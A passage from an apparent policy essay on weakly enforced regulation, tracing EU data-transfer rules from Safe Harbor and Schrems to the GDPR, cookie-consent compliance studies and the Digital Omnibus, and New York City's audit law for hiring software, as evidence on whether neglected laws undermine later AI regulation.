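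Even so, companies kept joining, and membership grew from about 400 in 2004 to more than 3,000 in 2013. Joining made their transfers lawful and cost them little. Pressure from Brussels also had some effect. In 2010 the Department of Commerce asked 18% of first-time applicants to improve their applications or privacy policies, and in 2013 it asked 56%.

### The Schrems judgment

In June 2013 Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, asked the Irish data-protection authority to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. He cited Edward Snowden's disclosures that month about surveillance by American intelligence agencies. The authority refused to investigate because the European Commission had already found that the Safe Harbor scheme gave adequate protection. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which referred the case to the EU's highest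 court.

In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the Safe Harbor decision invalid because the Commission had never established that American law in fact protected Europeans' data. The needs of national security overrode Safe Harbor's privacy principles, and Europeans had no legal remedy against surveillance. The ruling was not based on the false claims. The judges remarked that self-certification is reliable only if someone can detect and punish breaches in practice, but said they had no need to examine the principles themselves. They also held that the Commission could not stop national authorities from investigating complaints like Schrems's.

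The judgment is some of the best evidence for the stepping-stone side. The directive's transfer rule had gone almost unenforced for twenty years, yet it still gave one determined complainant a legal standard and an authority that had to consider his complaint. But he also needed courts willing to hear the case, and the judges relied heavily on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became binding only in 2009. A later complainant could not use an AI rule in this way if nobody could take it to court.

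The legal scholar Christopher Kuner is less hopeful. His *Reality and Illusion in EU Data Transfer Regulation Post Schrems* argues that the judgment shows EU law's tendency to focus on legal mechanisms more than on protection in practice. Later events give this some support. In 2016 the Commission replaced Safe Harbor with Privacy Shield, another scheme based on self-certification. The Court struck that down in 2020, when more than 5,300 companies relied on it. A third arrangement, from 2023, survived its first court challenge in September 2025.

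### From the directive to the GDPR

The replacement for the directive was nearly finished by the time of the judgment. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) drew on consultations that had begun in 2009. The Commission judged that the old framework "remains sound as far as its objectives and principles are concerned", but countries applied it differently, which left companies uncertain of the law and the public worried about using the internet. The Commission therefore wanted a more uniform law with strong enforcement.

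The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) lists first the barriers that fragmentation, legal uncertainty and inconsistent enforcement created for businesses and public authorities, and second people's lack of control over their data. International companies were tired of dealing with many versions of the same law and asked for a single set of rules. The directive had led some of the companies it regulated to support a stronger law, although they wanted uniformity, not larger fines. The evidence of the directive's failure was also weaker than reformers might have liked. In September 2011 the Commission's Impact Assessment Board, which reviewed such studies before publication, asked for more proof of fragmentation and inconsistent enforcement.

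The GDPR kept much of the old law. The impact assessment marks the GDPR's definitions of personal data, processing and controller (the organisation that decides how to use the data) as based on the 1995 text. The national authorities, the need for a lawful ground and the restriction on transfers abroad also remained. The GDPR built on an existing profession too, because the directive had allowed countries to excuse organisations from registering their data processing if they appointed an internal data-protection official. By 2008 pollsters could survey people doing such work in every member state, and 56% said they were familiar with their national law. The GDPR made such officials compulsory for public bodies and for companies that monitor people on a large scale.

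Other parts were new. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so governments could no longer write their own versions or delay for years. The GDPR also requires organisations to report data breaches and to assess risky projects in advance. It created the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together and can settle their disputes with binding decisions. Most importantly, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €400 million, nearly 300 times what Lidl paid in 2008.

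A fine of that size can make up for a low chance of detection. If a company has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fined for a breach, a €1.4 million fine has an expected cost of €1,400, which no large company would notice. A €400 million fine has an expected cost of €400,000, enough to pay several lawyers. The GDPR could therefore change large companies' behaviour even if the authorities were no better at finding breaches than before.

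### Would the GDPR have come anyway?

The Snowden disclosures, to which some people attribute the GDPR, began in June 2013, 17 months after the Commission published its proposal. They cannot explain why the Commission proposed a new law, but they may help explain why the law passed and how strict it was. The 2012 proposal set the highest fine at 2% of turnover. In March 2014, with the disclosures still in the news, the European Parliament voted for 5%, and the final text set it at 4%. The Parliament might have voted for more than 2% even without the disclosures.

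Safe Harbor's problems added to the pressure for reform. In October 2013, a press report about American companies' false data protection claims appeared just as Viviane Reding, the EU's justice commissioner, announced that national ministers strongly supported the new law, according to European Sources Online's *Hundreds of US companies make false data protection claims* (2013). Two years later, the Luxembourg government, which then chaired the ministers' meetings, argued that the Schrems judgment made finishing the reform more urgent, according to Lexgo's *The Commission's US Safe Harbour decision invalidated by the CJEU*. Negotiators reached agreement that December.

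The GDPR also had older causes. The Lisbon Treaty of 2009 gave the EU a specific power to legislate on data protection, and the internet had let companies collect more data. Thirteen of the fifteen member states already had data-protection laws before the directive. Without the directive, those laws might have diverged further, and companies would have had more reason to ask for a common law.

The directive's own contribution is easier to see in the countries that had no earlier law or authority. Italy and Greece legislated soon after 1995, and the countries that joined the EU in 2004 had to do so as a condition of membership. By 2012 every member state had an authority and some experience of the rules. That made a common regulation easier to agree on and run, which is the strongest reason to think the directive helped. The useful part of the weak law was therefore mostly its institutions,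 which governments had to pay for, and a law that only declared a principle would have left much less behind.

The case gives little sign that neglect of the directive damaged compliance with the GDPR, though nobody has measured this well. France was one of the countries where the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights had found few or no sanctions in 2010, yet in January 2019 its authority imposed the first very large GDPR fine, €50 million on Google. An authority with a record of leniency was able to become stricter once it had the power. A better test would compare companies across countries. In 2008, 41% of the Italian data-protection staff surveyed were in regular contact with their authority, against 1% in Austria. If companies in countries with little such contact later complied less with the GDPR, after allowing for the authorities' current budgets, that would support the erosion claim.

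### Enforcement and trust since 2018

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and its enforcement is much stronger than the directive's but still slow. National authorities have imposed fines totalling several billion euros. The largest was €1.2 billion, which the Irish authority imposed on Meta in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. In May 2025 the same authority fined TikTok €530 million, mainly for transfers to China. Under Safe Harbor, no authority was known to have suspended any transfers.

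The Meta fine came almost ten years after Schrems's first complaint. The Irish authority had not intended to impose a fine, but the European Data Protection Board required one.

Part of this slowness came from the old system. The European Commission had considered creating an EU agency to enforce the rules but kept the national authorities, which depend on their governments for money. Before the GDPR took effect, it was still urging member states to give the authorities enough money and staff. For a report published in 2024, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed officials from the authorities in all 27 member states, and many said they still had too few staff.

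The GDPR also introduced a new cause of delay. In cross-border cases, it gives the lead to the authority of the country where a company has its main European base. By the end of June 2019, the authorities had handled 516 cross-border cases through the new cooperation system, according to EUbusiness. Many of the largest American technology companies have their European base in Ireland, so the authority of a country of about five million people leads many of the most important cases. This bottleneck was partly a reaction to the old law, because companies had asked for a single authority after the directive left them dealing with many.

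The EU adopted a regulation in late 2025 that sets a general 15-month limit on cross-border investigations. It applies only from April 2027, so the older arrangements continue through 2026.

In a Eurobarometer survey published in 2024, 68% of respondents had heard of a national authority responsible for protecting their data, compared with 28% in 2008. The questions were not identical, but the difference is too large for wording alone to explain. Awareness rose by only a few points between surveys in the directive's later years, so enforcement or the publicity around the GDPR probably raised it more than simply having a law did.

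People can know about a data-protection authority without trusting it. The authorities now receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, which suggests that many people think complaining is worth the effort. But handling complaints takes staff time that the authorities could spend on their own investigations, and someone who waits years for an answer may well end up trusting the authority less than someone who has never heard of it.

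In November 2025 the Commission proposed to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data and relax some duties, including the duty to report data breaches, to reduce the burden on companies. In 2003 it had resisted changes of this kind because they would have lowered protection.

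## Cookie-consent rules in Europe

Almost everyone who uses the web in Europe encounters the EU's cookie rules daily, as banners asking for permission to track them, whereas in 2008 most Europeans did not know that their country had a data-protection authority. Websites broke the cookie rules on a huge scale for years, and regulators rarely intervened. If seeing one law ignored leads people to disregard others, cookie consent is a good place to look for that effect.

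### What the rules require

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser. The browser sends it back on later visits, which lets an online shop, for instance, remember what is in the basket. Advertising companies use cookies to follow people between sites. A newspaper's page may load an advertisement from an advertising company's server, which sets a cookie. If the reader later opens a recipe site that carries the same company's advertisements, the browser returns the cookie to the company, which can then tell that the same browser visited both sites.

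The EU first regulated cookies in the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. A site had to tell visitors clearly what it stored on their devices and offer them the right to refuse. In 2009 the EU replaced the right to refuse with a duty to get consent. The main exemption covered cookies strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for, such as a shopping basket.

Each member state had to write the change into its own law by 25 May 2011, but at first only five notified the Commission that they had done so, according to Open Rights Group's *Cookie Directive*. The national laws also differed. *4 Years of EU Cookie Law* (Trevisan, Traverso and colleagues, 2019) counted 11 member states that required explicit consent before a site set any tracking cookie. Nine accepted implied consent, such as scrolling down the page. Seven let sites set the cookies first if they displayed a notice and a way to opt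 out.

The GDPR made consent stricter from May 2018, because the ePrivacy Directive, which remained in force, takes its definition of consent from general data-protection law. Consent now had to be free, informed, specific and given by a clear action. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that a pre-ticked box did not count. The French regulator and others also concluded that refusing had to be as easy as accepting. The GDPR's fines were far larger than the penalties in most national cookie laws, and The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback* describes businesses rushing to add or improve their banners.

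### Why sites could ignore them

The directive left enforcement to national regulators and did not tell them how to check websites. Governments largely ignored its call for stronger powers. Trevisan and colleagues cite a review by the consultancy Deloitte that called enforcement "insufficient and inconsistent" and found that authorities mostly investigated after a complaint or specific warning.

Complaints were unlikely because visitors cannot see most breaches. Nothing changes on the screen when a site sets a tracking cookie before asking, and someone who clicks "reject" has no easy way to tell whether the site still tracks them. The rules also covered millions of sites, many run by small businesses. Some owners did not know which tracking tools their pages contained, so not every breach was deliberate.

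Regulators could have found many of these breaches, though. Trevisan and colleagues wrote a program that opened a site as a new visitor would and listed the cookies it set. With one university computer, they checked more than 35,000 sites in 15 days. Regulators could therefore have enforced the cookie rules, at least against the simplest breaches, but did not. No outsider could run a similar scan on the models that an AI company uses internally.

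### What researchers found

The team chose the 100 most popular sites in each of 25 categories in 25 countries, 21 of them in the EU, which gave 35,862 different sites. In April 2017 the program visited each site five times without clicking on anything. It recorded a breach only if a site set a cookie lasting at least a month from a company on two separate lists of advertising trackers. By this cautious measure, 49% of sites broke the directive, including 86% of news sites and 14% of sites about law and government.

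Some of these sites were not breaking their national law, because the team also counted sites in countries that accepted implied consent or an opt-out. The directive may also have had some effect, since the breach rate was higher for sites popular in the United States (62%) and Russia (83%), although those markets differ from Europe's in other ways too.

Trevisan and colleagues also used archived visits to 241 popular French, German and Italian sites to check whether compliance improved over time. They found 57% of the sites in breach in January 2015 and 56% in November 2018, six months after the GDPR took effect. Individual sites did react to local enforcement. The Italian newspaper *la Repubblica* had been setting as many as nine tracking cookies without consent, and cut them to one around June 2015, just after new Italian rules with penalties took effect.

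Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, collected the designs of the five most common ready-made consent banners on the 10,000 most popular sites in the United Kingdom. Only 11.8% met a minimal reading of the law. Under that reading, boxes could not be pre-ticked and refusing had to be as easy as accepting. In a field experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from a banner's first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020), in *Circumvention by design*, checked the consent notices of 300 news sites by hand. According to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness*, a 2023 review, 297 of the 300 used manipulative designs, known as dark patterns.

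Owners had a financial reason to leave out the refusal button. Suppose a site earns €100,000 a year from personalised advertising, all of it from the 80% of visitors who accept cookies. If a refusal button cuts that share to 58%, the site loses €27,500 a year. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, found 287 cases about cookies in a public database of decisions by European regulators and courts. Even if only three million sites used tracking cookies, fewer than one in 10,000 would have faced a case. At odds of one in 10,000, the fine would have to exceed €275 million to outweigh one year's lost income. Fines and bad publicity are a bigger threat to famous companies, which regulators are much more likely to pursue.

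Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect My Choice?*, checked whether sites respected visitors' choices. Many banners use a technical standard from IAB Europe, an advertising industry body, which records each visitor's choice in a code and passes it to advertisers. The researchers searched 28,257 European sites and found 1,426 that used the standard. Of these, 141 recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and 27 recorded consent after the visitor had refused. They tested 560 sites more closely and found at least one suspected breach on 54% of them.

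*Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection* (Bollinger et al., 2022) found at least one potential breach on 94.7% of almost 30,000 sites. The study also looked for errors such as a misleading expiry date or a cookie in the wrong category, so this figure does not mean that compliance had collapsed since 2017. Dimova and colleagues summarise two later studies that also found widespread non-compliance. One, from 2024, found that 72.2% of sites broke at least one GDPR requirement. The other, from 2025, judged only 15% of consent banners on popular sites minimally compliant.

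### Complaints and fines

Enforcement became more serious around 2021. In May of that year noyb, the campaign group that Maximillian Schrems founded after the Safe Harbor case, wrote to more than 500 websites about their cookie banners, all supplied by OneTrust. noyb gave the owners a chance to fix the problems before it went to regulators, and by August they had fixed 42% of them. It then filed 422 formal complaints.

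On 31 December 2021 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million. Both companies let visitors accept cookies with one click but made them click several times to refuse. In April 2022 Google announced a new banner, which it then introduced across the EU. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google another €325 million, partly over cookies. It also fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million for setting advertising cookies as soon as visitors arrived and continuing to use cookies after they refused.

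The CNIL could act against Google and Facebook because it used the French law implementing the older ePrivacy Directive. Under the GDPR's lead-authority system, the case would have gone first to Ireland, but the directive has no such system. France's highest administrative court approved the CNIL's use of the French law in January 2022. A law that regulators had neglected for years was therefore quicker to use than the stronger GDPR. This is good evidence for the stepping-stone side, although the GDPR's stricter definition of consent is what made the missing refusal button illegal.

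Dimova and colleagues replayed archived copies of 11,364 sites in 30 countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. On the 2,479 sites that had a cookie banner throughout, the share with both an "accept" and a "reject" button rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. The share grew fastest in 2022, after the French fines, and in a period that began in December 2023 and has no obvious single cause.

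The French sites changed at about the time one would expect if the fines mattered. They did not improve noticeably when the CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, or when the grace period ended in March 2021. But by March 2022, 16% more sites offered a refusal button, and nearly 22% more had added one by September. Only 81 French sites had a banner throughout, so changes at a few could shift these figures. One of the five researchers also works for the CNIL.

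It is harder to credit noyb with a separate effect. Among sites using OneTrust, the share with a refusal button rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022, a period that also includes the French fines. Banners from other suppliers and those that sites built themselves improved at about the same time.

Differences between countries also make the evidence harder to interpret. The table shows the share of sites with a refusal button in September 2024, alongside the cookie cases and fines that Dimova and colleagues counted.

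| Country | Sites with a refusal button | Cases | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 60.6% | 15 | none recorded |
| Spain | 43.2% | 74 | €37.0 million |
| Slovakia | 42.7% | none recorded | none recorded |
| France | 42.0% | 43 | €645.3 million |
| Netherlands | 25.8% | 14 | €1.2 million |
| Poland | 20.3% | 2 | €40,000 |
| Lithuania | 14.1% | none recorded | none recorded |

Across 23 countries, the average share of sites with a refusal button correlated with the number of cases (0.42) and more strongly with whether the regulator had published guidance (0.62). This may be because countries that care more about privacy have both busier regulators and better banners. Denmark came first despite having no recorded fines. Slovakia did well despite having no recorded cases, perhaps because fines elsewhere had changed the banners that international suppliers and companies used.

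These figures also allow a rough test of whether early neglect harmed later compliance. The Netherlands and Slovakia had the lowest breach rates in the EU in 2017, at 44% each. By 2024, the share of sites with refusal buttons was well above average in Slovakia and well below it in the Netherlands. Two countries compared on two different measures are weak evidence, but early compliance does not seem to have guaranteed compliance with the stricter rule.

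Roy's account of unenforced laws would predict the low starting point in 2018. On this account, websites had seen regulators ignore the old consent rule, so they waited to see whether anyone would enforce the new one, and changed their banners when regulators imposed heavy fines. But websites also stood to lose advertising income, which gave them a reason to wait regardless of what had happened before 2018. Either way, two or three large cases seem to have restored much of enforcement's credibility in France within a year, which suggests that this kind of damage can be temporary.

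### Fatigue, cynicism and resignation

Few people regularly check their privacy settings to see who has access to their search history, according to Euronews (2026). Researchers call it consent fatigue when people face a choice so often that they stop weighing it. Even before the GDPR applied, EU officials reviewing the directive warned that the stream of pop-ups led users to "blindly accept cookies". Clicking "accept" isn't evidence of what someone thinks of the law, though, because the person may want to read the page, not mind tracking, or be unable to find the other button.

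*Privacy Cynicism* (Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini, 2016) draws on focus groups in Germany to explain why people who worry about their data do little to protect it. It describes people who feel uncertain, powerless and mistrustful about how online services handle data, and who conclude that protecting themselves is pointless. This cynical attitude helps them keep using services they don't trust.

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation*, place more of the blame on companies. They define digital resignation as the feeling people have when they want to control the information companies hold about them but feel unable to. They argue that companies encourage this feeling, for instance by using jargon or calling a document a "privacy policy" when it mainly explains how the company uses people's data. A cookie banner that says the site values the visitor's privacy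 but hides the refusal button would fit their description.

Neither work examines whether cynical or resigned people have less respect for other laws. Hoffmann and colleagues write about mistrust of online services, and Draper and Turow about powerlessness towards companies. Someone could feel both and still want a strict AI law, and might want one more because of those feelings. The erosion claim requires that a neglected cookie rule lowers people's opinion of regulators, and that this makes them less likely to obey or support a different rule. Surveys that measure only attitudes to privacy cannot show this.

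### Two sources of resentment

People who resent the cookie rules may be reacting to websites that ignored the rules or to websites that obeyed them in a visible, tiresome and useless way. The claim that unenforceable rules erode the legitimacy of later regulation concerns the first case. The second is closer to symbolic compliance, which a regulator could cause by vigorously enforcing the wrong thing.

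For ordinary users, the banners are a more likely cause of any lost legitimacy than the cookies that sites set without asking, because users could see the banners but not the cookies. The nuisance also grew as the law became stronger. In Dimova and colleagues' sample, the share of sites with a detectable banner rose from 22% in 2018 to 36% in 2024.

Still, the two causes overlap, because much of what annoyed people about the banners also broke the rules. A site that does not track its visitors usually needs no banner, and a lawful banner lets them refuse in one click. Better enforcement could therefore put banners on more sites while making each one easier to dismiss.

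Dimova and colleagues found suppliers' consent-banner tools on 12% of sites in 2018 and 40% in 2024. These suppliers resemble the consultants and personnel managers in Lauren Edelman's study of American employers, who sold or ran the procedures that came to symbolize compliance. In 2024, 55% of banners from the supplier Cookiebot had a refusal button, compared with 13% from a free tool called Cookies Consent. Suppliers as a group reacted little to enforcement. Some also offer "consent optimization", testing designs to see which gets the most visitors to agree.

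Web developers and lawyers knew that sites were breaking the rules and that the banners did little. *Cookie consent fiasco*, a personal blog post, argues that developers could see the banners were meaningless, thought less of the law as a result, and saw no point in building "a good solution for a bad law". This is close to what the erosion claim predicts, but it is one person's opinion and concerns the same law, not a later one. IAPP's *Two years on*, written from inside TRUSTe, which sold cookie-compliance tools, recalls that by the end of 2012 people often cited the directive as an example of bad legislation. Yet TRUSTe's sales of those tools held up, so companies were paying to comply despite the law's poor reputation.

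Researchers could separate the two explanations with an experiment. They could give one group a browser extension that silently refuses every banner, show a second group how many tracking cookies each site set before they clicked, and let a third group browse as usual. If the first group came to think better of EU regulation, banners would be a cause of the resentment. If the second group came to think worse of it, and then took less care to follow an unrelated rule, that would be evidence for the erosion claim.

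### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission had tried to reform the banners before, proposing in 2017 to replace the ePrivacy Directive with a regulation that would let people set their preferences once, in the browser or device. Industry, campaigners and lawmakers could not agree, and in February 2025 the Commission moved to withdraw the proposal. A voluntary scheme in 2023 did not end the problem either.

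On 19 November 2025 the Commission tried again as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to cut the cost of complying with EU digital law. Its stated aims included limiting "consent fatigue", so the official case for reform rested more on the burden of banners than on the number of sites that broke the rules. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, simpler consent rules account for much of the savings the Commission expects from the package.

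The proposal would have moved the cookie rules into two new articles of the GDPR. Article 88a would have listed the purposes that need no consent and stopped sites from repeating a refused request for at least six months. Article 88b would have required sites to respect a choice that users set once in their browser. This could have dealt with both sources of resentment, because it would have removed many banners and left sites fewer ways to manipulate the choice. Dimova and colleagues recommend such a browser signal for similar reasons. These signals already exist, but *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) notes that sites have not widely adopted them. It adds that the advertising system typically sends users' data to other companies along with the refusal and relies on those companies to discard the data.

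Advertisers and publishers opposed the browser signal. IAB Europe's *Joint statement Digital Omnibus Article 88b* argues that browser-level choices give sites no chance to explain that advertising pays for their free content, and that the lost income would hurt independent media most. Other critics worried that browser makers would become gatekeepers, a serious concern because Google makes both the most popular browser and much of the advertising technology. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, attributes the removal of Article 88b from the member states' draft to intensive lobbying. noyb named Germany, France and Poland as the countries that had pushed for the removal, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*. In September 2026, 19 groups asked the EU to restore the article.

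On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position without either article. Its text keeps the rules in the ePrivacy Directive but exempts six purposes from consent, including measuring a site's audience and the performance of advertisements based only on the page's content, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany thought three months was long enough and had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the change first, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

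The cookie rules fit the concern that symbolic compliance can obstruct a stronger law. Banners gave advertisers and publishers a way to collect consent that they did not want to lose, and many of them resisted the measure that would have made refusal effective. But widespread violations of the cookie rules also gave researchers something to measure, and their evidence helped shape a later law. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* finds that research on manipulative banners influenced the EU's Digital Services Act, which explicitly restricts dark patterns, a wider subject than cookie consent.

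The Omnibus also relaxes parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the cookie, data-protection and AI changes as one effort to reduce businesses' costs. The AI part, which delays some of the act's duties, has been in force since July 2026, while the cookie part is still under negotiation. The Council's text would confirm that companies can rely on their "legitimate interests", instead of consent, to train AI on personal data.

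Including cookie and AI rules in a common package does not show that irritation with banners turned people against AI rules. CEPA's *Slaying the Cookie Monster*, a think-tank article, comes closest to making that argument. It warns that consent rules could deprive carmakers of the data they need for driverless cars, but its complaint is about cookie rules, not AI law. The EU also adopted the AI Act in 2024, after more than a decade of complaints about cookies, which counts against a strong version of the erosion claim. Annoyance with banners may instead have made it easier to present relief for business as relief for everyone, including on subjects that had nothing to do with banners.

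The cookie provisions are not yet law. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the data part of the package, and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Parliament can begin negotiating with the Council only after that, and it could still ask for the browser signal to be restored.

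## New York City's audit rule for hiring software

Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that employers use to rank job applicants, and nobody knows how many employers are breaking it. Researchers could count the websites that broke Europe's cookie rules because anyone's browser records which cookies a site sets. Outsiders have no similar way to check whether an employer uses ranking software, or how much attention its recruiters pay to the ranking.

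### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers employers and employment agencies that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. It applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement.

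An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days beforehand, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool will assess. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

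The auditor compares how the tool treats people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor mainly looks at the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. In an example in the city's rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2%) and 215 of 412 white men (52.2%), which gives the women a ratio of 0.789. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination.

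Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that employers need not do anything about a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor in the example could have left Native American women out of the calculation because they made up less than 2% of the applicants, which would have removed the only ratio below 0.8. The exemption exists because small groups give unstable figures. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, the ratio would have been 0.90.

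The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could therefore owe between $182,000 and about $546,500. Unlike the Illinois duty to report on video interviews, this law carries a penalty that many firms would notice.

The City Council passed the law in November 2021, to take effect on 1 January 2023. The department first postponed enforcement until 15 April 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Updates Proposed Rules & Announces Public Hearing* (2023), and then until 5 July. Meanwhile, it held two rounds of public comment on its rules.

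### How an employer can decide that it is exempt

Many of the comments concerned the phrase "substantially assist". Under the final rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring résumés. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions and gives a test, an interview and references 20% each. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other factor. The other weights the score and an interview equally, at 50% each. It relies on the software more, but it can conclude that it needs no audit as long as the score never overrules the interviewer. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and many recruiters have probably never written any down.

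For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts who worked with the law in its first months, and analysed 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. They conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. The auditors they interviewed would have gained business from a wider definition, and some of the researchers had submitted comments of their own. The department also widened one part of the definition in the final version, on what counts as machine learning or AI. Still, the conclusion fits the small number of audits found so far.

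Even willing employers had trouble complying. Most rent their software from vendors, and the law places no duty on vendors, largely because few are based in the city. The auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. They also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and the city does not approve or license auditors.

### What 155 investigators could and could not find

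In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) sent 155 student investigators to look at 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Calculating a compliance rate from these numbers requires knowing how many of the 391 employers the law covers. If it covers all of them, 5% published an audit. If it covers a fifth of them (about 78), 23% did. If it covers only the 18 that published one, all of them complied. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this problem and stress that it describes what the public knows, not what the employer has done.

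An employer with no audit on its website might not use hiring software, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept the results private. Withholding the results can make financial sense, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the city's fines. The audits the students found contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% were above 0.8. Employers with worse results may not have published them.

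*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough search, which took hundreds of hours and found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. It found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but not all such software scores people, so the gap between these figures overstates how many employers are breaking the law.

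The number of known audits grew even though no company was fined. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black could find results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). A year later, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) put the number at about 25, although two companies had since taken theirs down. Some of this growth must reflect better searching. Still, it suggests that employers did not stop complying in large numbers as they saw that nobody enforced the law.

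The published audits are also less informative than they seem, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84, and rejects another 20 people who left the question blank. If all 20 were women, the tool selected 42 of 120 women, or 35%, and the true ratio is 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues show that many audited tools could fall below 0.8 in this way. Some employers also replaced each year's audit with the next at the same web address, so nobody could compare them unless a researcher had saved the earlier one.

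### Waiting for complaints

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Its guide asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. Candidates normally learn about the tool from the notice, so those who never receive one have the least information to put in a complaint, even though they have the best reason to make one. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring software, told Columbia News Service that rejected job-seekers are "none the wiser" about what happened.

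The department said in 2024 that it had received no complaints. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), a local news story written with the help of AI, reports two complaints in the law's first two years.

In June 2025, the department's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that Bill de Blasio's administration had given it no new resources for the law (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). De Blasio had left office three and a half years earlier, so his successor had had time to provide resources. Mayuga promised to continue an "education-first approach".

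It is unclear how much more the department could have done. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but state auditors later concluded that it could act without a complaint and rarely did. Checking whether a company has posted an audit needs no special power, so that part of the law was enforceable but went unenforced. Finding out how much weight recruiters give to a score requires access to the company. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but in a discussion of the city's consumer law, not hiring. Without access to companies, the rule on who is covered is close to unenforceable.

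### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement system ineffective.

State auditors first tested the complaints system, which runs through 311, the city's general telephone line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software never reached the department. One operator told a caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

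The auditors then repeated the department's review of 32 companies. They found at least 17 possible problems where the department had found one, including problems with the independence of the companies' bias auditors, the data used in the bias audits and the way companies posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help, although it had an arrangement to do so.

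All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers that had published audits. The city therefore examined employers that had tried to comply and overlooked those that had published nothing. An employer deciding whether to post its audit next year could conclude that posting it invites scrutiny. Bhattacharya and Daouk found a similar harm to law-abiding firms in stock markets, but here the regulator adds to the harm by checking only those that have already complied.

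The department accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better records, checks on whether employers renew their audits, and more help from the technology office. But it refused to study why so few people complain, to look for unreported violations, or to investigate fully the possible violations the auditors had found. It said it lacked the resources and there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Under null compliance, the department would not find such evidence unless it looked for it.

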